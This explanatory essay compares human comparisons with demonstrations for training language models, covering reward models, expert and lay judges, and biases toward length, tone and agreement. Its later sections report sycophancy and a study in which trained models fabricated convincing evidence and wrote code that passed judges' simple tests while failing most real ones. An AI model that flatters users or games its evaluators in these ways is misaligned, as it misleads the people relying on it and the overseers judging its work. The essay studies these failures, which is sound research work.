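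That decision made sense even if the annotators were mediocre judges, because the model already wrote about as well as they did. However, Meta's researchers preferred comparisons to other kinds of judgment mainly because comparisons let them collect a wider variety of prompts, rather than for their reliability.

### What else changed

None of these projects tested what the same people could have achieved by spending the same time on demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues say their comparisons took thousands of hours, and that also collecting demonstrations on that scale would have been prohibitively expensive. The demonstrations they used came from Reddit, so the comparison-trained models benefited from far more paid, carefully supervised work.

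The amount of data also differed. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four answers make six pairs, so their 33,000 rankings contained at least 198,000 comparisons, compared with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. All three projects added comparisons to a model that had already learned from demonstrations, so their results show that both kinds of data together beat demonstrations alone, but not that comparisons beat demonstrations.

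The training method changed along with the data, too. A developer can fit a model directly to either kind of data, or use either kind to learn a reward and then apply reinforcement learning:

| Data | Direct training | Learned reward, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Comparisons | Direct preference optimization | RLHF |

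Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's actions. The early projects compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF, so their results may be due as much to reinforcement learning as to human comparisons.

### Two uses of the same comparisons

Swamy and colleagues isolated the effect of the training method by comparing direct preference optimization with a two-stage method that uses a reward model, using the same human comparisons for both. Their work therefore doesn't show whether developers should collect comparisons or demonstrations, but it helps explain why models trained on comparisons did so well.

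They began by proving that, under ideal conditions, the second stage should add nothing. Suppose a model writes summary A 60% of the time and summary B 20% of the time. If we use the logarithm of each probability as a score, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that judges will choose A with a probability of

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

Direct training adjusts the model's probabilities until they predict the judges' choices as well as possible. If the best fit makes summary A three times as likely as summary B, a reward model with the same range of possible scores will make the same prediction about the judges by scoring A higher than B by ln 3, or about 1.10. In the simplest version of the theory, reinforcement learning then makes each summary's probability proportional to e raised to its score, so A is again three times as likely as B.

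The proof assumes perfect training at both stages and a reward model that can express exactly the same preferences as the language model. The data-processing inequality supports the same conclusion, since no new human judgments enter after the reward model has learned from the comparisons.

In practice, the second stage helped. Swamy and colleagues trained models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They started the reward model from the same fine-tuned language model as in direct training and gave it the same data. For each post, they had the language model write 25 summaries and paired the ones with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. They trained on these new pairs with the same algorithm and settings as in direct training, so only the data differed.

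OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries, and the two-stage method's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher at every amount of human data tested. Since people did not judge the summaries, the size of this advantage depends on how GPT-4o judges summaries. But the two-stage method also did better on a measure that didn't involve GPT-4o, based on how well the model fitted the human comparisons and how close it stayed to the original model.

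Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations that they found inadequate:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The model's own summaries add information | The reward model that scores them learned from the same human comparisons |
| Direct training lets the model drift too far from the original | The gap remained when both methods used the same penalty for drifting |
| Extra summaries make training easier | Nearly tripling the number of posts barely improved the results |
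| Reward models make better use of varied data | A second stage still improved a directly trained model when all the training summaries came from one model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar text | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar text, which this explanation does not account for |

The result of the test with summaries from one model was less clear than it looks in the table. When the second stage started from the original fine-tuned model instead of the directly trained one, it did only about as well as direct training. Swamy and colleagues accept that some of these factors may contribute to the gap.

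### Why a reward may be easier to learn

They instead favour the explanation that a neural network needs fewer examples to learn what a good summary looks like than to learn how to write one. In their maze example, a network can learn the reward just by learning that people prefer routes that reach the exit without going through walls, whereas learning the route directly requires learning which way to turn at every point. Reinforcement learning can work out the turns from the reward, and it only has to search among behaviours that would be best under some fairly simple reward.

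If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, a small reward model should be good enough. Swamy and colleagues had reward models of different sizes pick the best of several summaries written by a language model. A reward model much smaller than the language model did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

They also tested two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. In one, the models wrote summaries of only two words, which require almost no planning. The second stage raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In the other, the reward depended on how many words a summary shared, in the same order, with a particular reference summary. A network can only score this accurately if it has learned the reference summary, in which case it could write that summary itself. The second stage gave no improvement on this task.

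Both results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement with any method. "Easier" here means easier for a neural network to learn from examples. Even if people find summaries just as hard to judge as to write, their judgments could still be easier for a network to learn than their writing.

Later theory supports part of this account. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2026) constructs a case with a simple underlying reward in which the two-stage method needs far fewer comparisons than direct training. But it also proves that either method can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the language model is less able to represent the right solution.

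### When demonstrations work better

Judges can only choose among the answers they see. If a model gives the right kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 25 answers will include one about 2.5% of the time. If it does so once in a million attempts, the chance falls to about 0.0025%, and judges will almost never be able to reward it. A single demonstration gives the model such an answer to learn from directly.

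Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied less extreme cases in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. When good answers were unlikely but possible, training on the model's own new answers quickly shifted probability towards some of the good ones, while supervised training on the preferred answers shifted it too slowly. When good answers were already likely, supervised training could work well. Comparisons are therefore most useful for behaviour that a model sometimes produces but not often enough.

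Games provide some evidence on behaviour that a program almost never produces. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. Programs trained with Brown and colleagues' ranking method could not beat the best beginner's game. They describe work by Aytar and colleagues (2018), who trained a program on videos of experts playing Montezuma's Revenge and rewarded it for reaching the same points in the game. The program played well but could not outperform the experts. On Hero, a program trained by imitation scored 2,167 and one trained on rankings scored 0, though the imitating program still did much worse than the demonstrators.

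A model can also lose a skill if its training no longer includes good examples of it. At one stage, Meta's researchers trained each version of Llama 2 only on the best answers from the version before, as chosen by a reward model. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. The researchers reported considerable improvement after adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. These examples were the model's own answers, but a developer could also use poems written by people.

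Demonstrations are also an efficient way to specify a format. Suppose a company's format consists of ten independent yes-or-no choices, such as whether to start with a greeting and whether to end with a reference number. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible formats. A comparison provides at most one bit of information, so identifying the right format takes at least ten comparisons even with a perfect judge, and more if the model doesn't produce suitable pairs. A single example reply can show all ten choices, but it doesn't show which of its features matter. If the example happens to be short, the model may wrongly conclude that every reply should be short, so a few varied examples are safer.

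The imitation ceiling matters less when the goal is to copy someone. A novelist who wants a model to continue a chapter in their own style may not want the sentences most judges would prefer. Pooling many people's comparisons could even remove what makes the style distinctive. But a person's own work is a good demonstration only if they want more of the same, and the passengers who preferred a more cautious driving style than their own did not.

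A small number of good demonstrations can also be enough to teach a capable model how to respond to instructions. Meta's researchers got better results when they set aside millions of examples from other sources and used fewer, better ones of their own. They note that Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with LIMA, a model trained on a small, carefully chosen set of examples. By contrast, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons made their reward model only about 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and Meta's reward models were still improving after more than a million comparisons. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that a developer with a small budget should start with demonstrations.

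### Turning one kind of data into the other

Developers can also use comparisons to produce demonstrations. For Llama 2, Meta's researchers had the model write several answers to each prompt, picked the one with the highest predicted reward, and used it for supervised fine-tuning. They used only this method for the early versions and later added reinforcement learning. They also trained the smaller models on the largest model's best answers. The models still learned by imitation, but the examples could be better than anything the annotators would have written.

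Rankings can also be generated from demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum trained a program to imitate a demonstrator, then added increasing amounts of random noise to its actions. They assumed that noisier behavior was worse, which gave them a ranking without any human judgments. A reward model trained on this ranking often led to much better performance than the demonstrations, so beating a demonstrator does not always require human comparisons. Finding noise that damages the right qualities is harder for text. For example, a reward model trained on medical answers with added spelling mistakes would learn to penalize misspellings rather than wrong doses.

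Simply relabelling demonstrations as comparisons may add nothing. Some researchers treat each human answer as the winner of a comparison with the model's own answer. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in a simple version of this method, the average training update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning. The noisy games helped because they came with an added assumption about which behaviour was worse.

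Using both kinds of data can also bring back the imitation ceiling. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games with demonstrations and thousands of human comparisons. According to Brown, Goo and colleagues, the programs often played much worse than the demonstrator, because part of the training kept favouring the demonstrator's actions over the alternatives. InstructGPT was trained on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, so it could move away from what the labellers had written.

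## What expertise changes

Suppose three people compare two chatbot answers about a new medicine. The first is an expert, a pharmacist who could have written an answer herself. The second is an experienced user, who couldn't have written one but has taken similar medicines for years and knows what patients need to be told. The third is a novice who knows nothing about medicines. Their choices look the same in a dataset, but the pharmacist's cost far more. Whether her choices are worth the extra money depends on which mistakes expertise prevents.

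### Specialists who agree on which eye is worse

Retinopathy of prematurity is an eye disease of premature babies that can cause blindness. Doctors look at the blood vessels at the back of the eye and decide whether they are swollen and twisted enough to count as "plus disease", which usually means the baby needs treatment. A milder category is called "pre-plus".

In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), six specialists with at least ten years' experience each classified 34 photographs as normal, pre-plus or plus, and also compared them in pairs. Their diagnoses agreed poorly, with an average weighted kappa of 0.27 and only 0.06 for the two who agreed least. But the rankings calculated from their comparisons had an average correlation of 0.84 and a minimum of 0.74.

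Kappa and correlation measure different things, so the gap between 0.27 and 0.84 doesn't show how much better comparing is. Suppose two doctors rank 30 eyes in exactly the same order, but one diagnoses plus disease in the worst 5 and the other in the worst 20. Their rankings have a correlation of 1. They give the same diagnosis for 15 of the 30 eyes, or 50%, and kappa corrects this for chance:

chance agreement = (5/30 × 20/30) + (25/30 × 10/30) = 0.39

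kappa = (0.50 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.18

Specialists can therefore agree perfectly about which eyes are worse while agreeing very little on the diagnosis. In a companion paper with the same main title, Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues found this pattern among eight specialists. Each consistently applied their own cut-off for how abnormal the vessels must be for the diagnosis.

A consistent cut-off is a form of severity, which comparisons cancel out, but averaging diagnoses can also deal with it. When Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues ranked the eyes by the specialists' average diagnosis, the order had a correlation of 0.92 with the order from comparisons.

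A finer scale can help too. In *Evaluation of a novel retinopathy of prematurity severity scale*, Campbell, Kim and colleagues later had five graders rate 499 photographs from 1 to 9, with three points for each of the old categories. The average kappa was 0.67 and the average correlation was 0.88, about as high as for comparisons. The graders worked together and the photographs were different, so this doesn't show that the scale is better than comparing. Graders may have agreed more than they did with the old categories because a rating of 7 only means the disease is worse than a 6, while a diagnosis of plus disease means the baby should be treated.

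Someone still has to decide which babies to treat, but a ranking lets them apply the same cutoff to every eye. Similarly, a developer could use doctors' comparisons to rank chatbot replies about chest pain and then set one cutoff for all of them, so that the cutoff doesn't depend on which doctor saw a reply.

The graders without specialist knowledge also did well. When specialists and other graders, two of whom were not doctors, compared a larger set of 100 photographs, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.97. These photographs were probably easier, since in the companion paper specialists' diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis for 80% to 94% of a set of 100 photographs but only 29% to 79% of a set of 34. Still, the result suggests people don't need a medical degree to see which of two sets of blood vessels is more twisted.

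### Judging mathematics without knowing any

Mathematics is a harder test for novices, because an answer can look good and be wrong. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock (2014) gave first-year mathematics students 15 minutes to explain the properties of an unusual function, using words, symbols or diagrams. Over the next week, 193 students compared one another's answers online, without a mark scheme, and chose the one that showed the better conceptual understanding. Nine postgraduate mathematicians and 11 lecturers also compared the answers, as did nine social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus.

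The researchers split the students and the experts into two groups each and used 1,217 comparisons from every group. Hamilton (2021), in *Comparative Judgement in Undergraduate Mathematics*, reports the correlations between the resulting scores. If the scores follow normal curves, a correlation of r means that two sets of scores put a share of ½ + arcsin(r)/π of all pairs in the same order, which gives the last column:

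| Whose scores | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| One group of experts and the other | 0.86 | 83% |
| One group of students and the other | 0.72 | 76% |
| Students and experts | 0.77 | 78% |
| Novices and experts | 0.64 | 72% |

Jones and Alcock included the novices to see how well someone could judge answers from surface features alone, such as neatness and layout. They expected the novices' judgments to correlate only weakly with the experts', but the novices ordered 72% of pairs as the experts did, compared with 50% for guessing. Students who understand calculus well probably also write clearer answers, so clarity is a useful clue. It stops being useful if a language model writes equally clearly whether it is right or wrong.

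The students may have relied on the same clues. In an earlier analysis of the same exercise, which Hamilton also describes, the students' ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the novices' and 0.63 with that of the experts, who in that analysis were only the nine postgraduates. In interviews, the researchers showed people three pairs of answers and scored each choice from −3 to 3. Choices that agreed with the experts' ranking got a positive score, which was higher if the person was more confident. The average was 2.14 for seven experts, −0.44 for nine students and −0.33 for three novices. The interviews covered too few pairs and people to prove much, but they suggest that students whose pooled choices look good can individually do badly on particular pairs.

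The novices, who knew no calculus, were also very consistent. The usual reliability formula gave 0.97 for their scores, compared with 0.89 and 0.93 for the two groups of experts and 0.73 and 0.86 for the two groups of students. The software chose pairs adaptively, which inflates such figures, and the 2019 meta-analysis of comparative judgement found that novices usually need more comparisons than experts. Still, a developer who selected labellers by reliability in this study would have chosen the novices over the experts.

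People without much expertise may gain more from comparing than experts do, because they have no settled standard for judging an item on its own. In *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement*, Jones and Wheadon (2015) had 157 pupils aged 13 to 15 judge 24 answers to a question about fractions. Pupils who compared answers produced reliable and valid scores, while pupils who rated each answer from 0 to 100 did not. The raters had no examples of good and bad answers, only the instruction that 0 meant "could not be worse" and 100 meant "could not be better". Jones and Wheadon say they wouldn't recommend this way of rating and don't consider it a test of ordinary marking. Walland and Benton's experienced examiners, who had a mark scheme, rated essays well.

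### Trained writers and ordinary readers

Fiction has no equivalent of the false statement that an expert can point to in a mathematics answer, so training may change what readers want as well as what they notice. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions, which included 20 samples of each author's work.

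The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Nobody judged their own work. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works and repeated the comparisons. The table shows roughly how often each group chose the AI passage:

| | Trained writers | Ordinary readers |
|---|---|---|
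| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Better written, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |
| Better written, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |

The figures for the prompted models come from the published odds ratios, which look more dramatic. The ratio for the writers' judgments of quality is 0.13, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the writers' preferences for human work as six- to eight-fold. But they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the preference. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI,

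odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

so a ratio of 0.13 means that about 27% of choices went to the AI, or fewer than three choices for the human passage to each one for the AI.

The trained writers agreed with one another much more than the ordinary readers did, with kappa ranging from 0.41 to 0.67 for the writers and from 0.08 to 0.26 for the readers. The researchers required written reasons and excluded people who rushed, so carelessness alone does not explain the readers' disagreement. The readers had different tastes, but as a group they still preferred the prompted models' prose to the human writers'. Adding more readers would have made that result more certain without bringing it closer to the trained writers' judgment.

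Writers and ordinary readers seem to judge differently partly because they notice different things. The writers were less likely to choose a passage from a prompted model if an AI detector rated it machine-like, and clichés explained about 16% of this effect. Ordinary readers did not penalise such passages. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs of machine writing, and the gap between the two groups' judgments of quality shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12.

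The fine-tuning used demonstrations, not preferences. The model learned from the famous authors' own writing, while its human competitors were less established writers working from 20 samples. The model could therefore beat them without exceeding the imitation ceiling, which here is the famous authors' own writing. The experiment shows that fine-tuning on good demonstrations can produce writing that both experts and lay people prefer. It is weaker evidence of how current models write when simply prompted, because the three models date from 2024.

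A company that sells stories to the public needn't treat the ordinary readers' preference as a mistake, though a literary magazine would have more reason to follow the writers. A developer who pooled everyone's choices would mostly get the readers' taste, since the readers outnumbered the writers by 18 to 1. Comparing short passages may also favor clichéd prose, because a phrase that seems vivid once in 450 words could become tiresome when repeated over a whole novel.

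### Professionals judging a colleague's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested AI systems on tasks that professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, created from their own work. These professionals had an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from a professional and an AI system. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best system, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Later models have overtaken all the systems in that test, but we can still learn about the judges from the results.

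Two professionals who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them called it a tie. If there were no ties and all disagreement came from independent random errors, each judge would pick the better work about 82% of the time, and adding a few more judges would settle most cases. But one lawyer may value completeness and another brevity, in which case there may be no single right answer for a majority to find.

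Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other professionals to look again at the comparisons that OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost:

| Verdict on the AI's work | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Better than the human's after all | about 23% |
| Acceptable, but not as good | about 48% |
| Bad or catastrophic | about 29% |

About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, for example because the work insulted a customer or contained a wrong diagnosis. The win rate doesn't reflect how severe a loss is, because every loss counts the same.

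Most later users of these tasks can't afford an hour of a professional's time for every comparison. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses a language model as the judge. In a check of three such judges, any two gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. This is close to the 71% for professionals, though the two figures measure agreement differently. But AI judges can share biases, so agreement between them doesn't show that an accountant would agree too. OpenAI's automated judge, based on GPT-5, agreed with professionals 66% of the time, and less often when it judged the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that language models tend to favour their own answers.

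### Habit and haste

Expertise helps most when a judge would otherwise miss an error. A mathematician can spot a false claim in a neat answer, and a trained writer a cliché. A novice who can't see the problem won't find it by comparing more pairs, though a critique from another AI system may help. But experts also have habits, some of which affect comparisons too.

Campbell, Kim and colleagues describe several biases among retinopathy specialists. Doctors in different regions diagnose plus disease differently, which suggests that they learned different standards. Doctors are also more likely to diagnose it in a baby whose background makes severe disease more likely. Comparing two photographs should remove the effect of a regional standard, but it should not remove the second bias if the doctor knows that only one of the babies is at high risk. In that case, hiding the information about risk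 would help more than using a more skilled doctor.

People also favour their own work. Because of a limitation in the software, Jones and Alcock's students saw their own answer in 29 comparisons, and they chose it all 29 times. The researchers removed those choices, along with all the choices of one mathematics postgraduate who had spent under ten seconds on most of them, probably too little time to read the answers and apply their knowledge of calculus.

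Judges' experience has to match the work they are judging. Whitehouse and Pollitt present evidence that people who compare students' essays need to be teaching at the students' level. A long-term patient may be a better judge than a professor of pharmacology of whether a chatbot's reply is clear to patients.

### Using an expert's time well

The number of comparisons a developer could collect in place of one demonstration depends on the field. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $75 for a passage and $75 for ten comparisons of quality. In GDPval, a task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and judging an AI system's attempt at it took 109, so a professional could make fewer than four comparisons in the time one demonstration took. Because a model learns much more from a finished report than from a single choice, demonstrations are a relatively good use of experts' time when the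 work takes a long time to check.

An expert can also review an AI system's attempt first and do the task only if the attempt isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the average time as

time = AI's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes

where w is the share of attempts that are good enough. They used the share that beat the human's work, which was 39% for GPT-5. The total is 5 + 109 + 246, or 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. For the older GPT-4o, w was 12.5% and the total was 464 minutes, so reviewing its work first wasted time. At GPT-5's speed, reviewing first saves time if w is above about 28%.

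This estimate probably understates the saving, because it assumes that the professional starts again whenever GPT-5's attempt loses, even though other professionals found many of those attempts acceptable. But it leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

Often the expert can correct the attempt instead of starting again. An accountant who has spent 109 minutes on a report and found one wrong tax rate may need only a few more minutes to fix it. The corrected report serves as a demonstration, and it can also be paired with the original as a comparison. The two versions differ only in the tax rate and whatever depends on it, so a reward model can't learn from the pair that length or tone made one better. If the expert had only chosen between two complete reports, the model would have to infer which of their many differences mattered.

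Corrections and demonstrations are especially valuable when all of a model's answers share a mistake, such as the same wrong tax rate, because even an expert has no right answer to choose. Comparisons are a better use of the expert's time when the model already performs about as well as the expert. Both groups of readers preferred the fine-tuned model's passages to the trained writers' on average, so training the model on more of those writers' imitations would probably have made it worse. The writers could still have helped improve it by choosing its best passages.

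## Hard tasks: close pairs and work the judge cannot check

An accountant comparing two tax reports may pick the worse one because they are almost equally good, or because she doesn't notice that it contains a wrong rate. Both mistakes count equally toward her error rate, but the first loses her client almost nothing, while the second may lose her client a lot of money.

### Nearly equal answers

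The Bradley-Terry formula shows how a judge's accuracy depends on the gap in quality between two answers. The last column multiplies the gap by the chance of a wrong choice, which gives the average quality lost per comparison:

| Gap in quality | Judge picks the better answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.14 |
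| 4 | 98% | 0.07 |

Judges' accuracy is 50% when the two answers are equal, rises steeply as the gap between them grows, and then levels off near 100%. The average loss peaks at 0.28, when the gap is about 1.3, because judges rarely choose the worse answer when the gap is large and lose little by choosing it when the gap is small.

Judges' errors on close pairs are mostly random, so adding judges helps, but slowly. A majority of 11 judges is right 95% of the time when the gap is 1, but reaching the same accuracy with a gap of 0.1 takes about 1,080 judges. Few developers would pay for that many, and they don't need to, because if two kinds of answer each win about half the time, the reward model gives them similar scores, which is nearly correct.

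Low agreement is therefore not a concern when the pairs are close. With a gap of 0.1, two careful judges agree only about half the time. OpenAI's researchers disagreed with one another on about a quarter of their pairs of summaries, and some of those pairs may have been near-ties.

All this assumes that judges break near-ties at random. Suppose instead that they all slightly prefer longer answers, which adds 0.25 to the longer answer's score on the same scale. A shorter answer that is better by only 0.1 then trails by 0.15, and judges pick it 46% of the time. Adding judges doesn't help, because they share the preference. Picking the worse answer in any one of these pairs still loses very little quality, but a reward model trained on many of them will learn to reward length.

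### When the judge misses the difference

A slight preference for length does far more damage when judges can't see the difference in quality. The formula can include this:

P(better answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v × gap + style))

Here v is the share of the gap that the judge notices, and "style" is the better answer's advantage in appearance, which is negative if the worse answer looks better. In the earlier example of two policies, a dangerous medical answer was 20 points worse than a safe one. A doctor who notices the whole gap (v = 1) will almost never pick the dangerous answer. A judge who notices none of it (v = 0) goes by appearance alone. If the dangerous answer is longer, style is −0.25 and the safe answer wins 44% of the time. The average loss is 56% of 20, or 11.2 points, which is over 200 times the loss from a gap of 0.1.

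Confident tone is one feature that can hide mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer in different tones, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves, about 60 for each instruction:

| Instruction to the model | Answers with errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with errors, according to researchers |
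|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported errors about half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only a tenth as often in authoritative ones. Their instructions were to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for several kinds of error. The median pay was over £13 an hour, so most of them probably spent less than three minutes on each pair.

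Other people rated the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness, though Hosking and colleagues point out that answers may also seem more assertive because they are good. In an earlier part of the project, refusing to answer lowered the quality rating far more than a factual error did. These judges saw two answers at a time, so seeing a second answer does not stop a confident tone from influencing judges.

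*Style Over Substance* (2025) also reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Anyone can see that an answer is short, but to spot a false date a judge has to know the right one or look it up.

### Length and formatting in public votes

Much larger collections of votes show the effect of length. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site added differences in style to the formula, so that length and formatting got scores of their own:

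| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 |
| Number of lists | 0.031 |
| Number of headings | 0.024 |
| Amount of bold text | 0.019 |

LMSYS measured each difference in length or formatting relative to the two answers' combined total, so 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one. It then put these features on a common scale. If one unit on that scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one unit longer beats an equally good one about 56% of the time. Formatting has a much smaller effect.

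A lead of six percentage points makes little difference in a single vote but can greatly change the ranking of models that are close in quality. When LMSYS adjusted for style, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The same site, by then called LMArena, added emojis and tone to its formula in April 2025. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But when the formula included all of these features together, length still had a score of 0.24, no tone had a score of more than 0.05 in either direction, and emojis made almost no difference. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time. The company, now called Arena, suggests that some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

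The adjustments can't prove that voters are biased. A longer answer may win because it explains the reasoning, in which case subtracting the effect of length also subtracts some real quality. LMSYS acknowledges this and says randomised trials would be needed to settle it. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) uses the same approach, adjusting for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

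Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, attributes 61% of the average user's welfare gain from better models to improvements in model intelligence, so style explains less than half of it. For coding, the share from intelligence is 71%. The higher share for coding fits the formula, since programmers can often run the code and see whether it works.

### Agreeing with the user

Judges may also favour answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. Researchers call a model's tendency to give such answers sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 human comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had released. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then worked out which features predicted the human choice.

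Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer judges chose, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Judges also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal, but the two preferences conflict when the user's beliefs are false.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues created that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers compared an answer that endorsed the user's mistake with one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The researchers had selected the endorsing answers from thousands of attempts so that they would be as convincing as possible. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconception, and they couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the misconceptions that Claude 2, an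 Anthropic model from 2023, found most plausible.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 did no better. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the endorsement above the explained correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the detailed endorsement above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that agreeing with the user raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The reward model will then give agreement a bonus of ln(0.56 / 0.44), or 0.24. In theory, reinforcement learning with the penalty described earlier changes the odds of an answer as follows:

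new odds = old odds × e^(bonus / β)

With β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.24 multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 11, so a model that agreed with the user half the time before training will agree 92% of the time afterwards. Random errors create no consistent bonus for training to enlarge. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses in more detail how this effect passes from the preference data through the reward model to the model's behaviour.

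*From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples can create a significant bias towards a particular format even when they make up less than 1% of the data.

Real training is less predictable than the formula. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two forms. The reward model favored both truthful and sycophantic answers, and which kind scores highest depends on the answers available.

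Comparisons are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, taken from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped a correct answer when the user objected, but every version with further training gave in. The stages included supervised fine-tuning, so demonstrations may also teach a model to give in. It is also hard to say when giving in counts as flattery. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that researchers rarely ask people whether they find the answers sycophantic.

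### More approval without more correct answers

If judges reward what looks right, training could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

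One version of the story model was trained with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and the other with a reward model based on earlier human judgments of similar arguments. The programming model got a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

New judges then assessed answers from before and after the reinforcement learning, one at a time. They had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program, and earned more if they were right. Approval means the share of answers that judges thought were correct:

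| | Stories, reward from Arena votes | Stories, reward from earlier judgments | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 41%, 48% | 43%, 59% | 31%, 46% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 47%, 70% | 41%, 65% | 30%, 48% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The trained story models made up evidence that was more convincing and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test a judge wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

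The time limit helps explain the errors on stories. A typical story was about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long and took roughly 15 minutes to read. Judges had three minutes, so they could only skim it for evidence. The people who set the correct answers worked in groups of three to five without a time limit.

### A challenge to the experiment

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input did not include the story. The model being trained could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training,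 the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the version based on Arena votes, this time using full stories, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. Giving both models the whole story therefore made a large difference.

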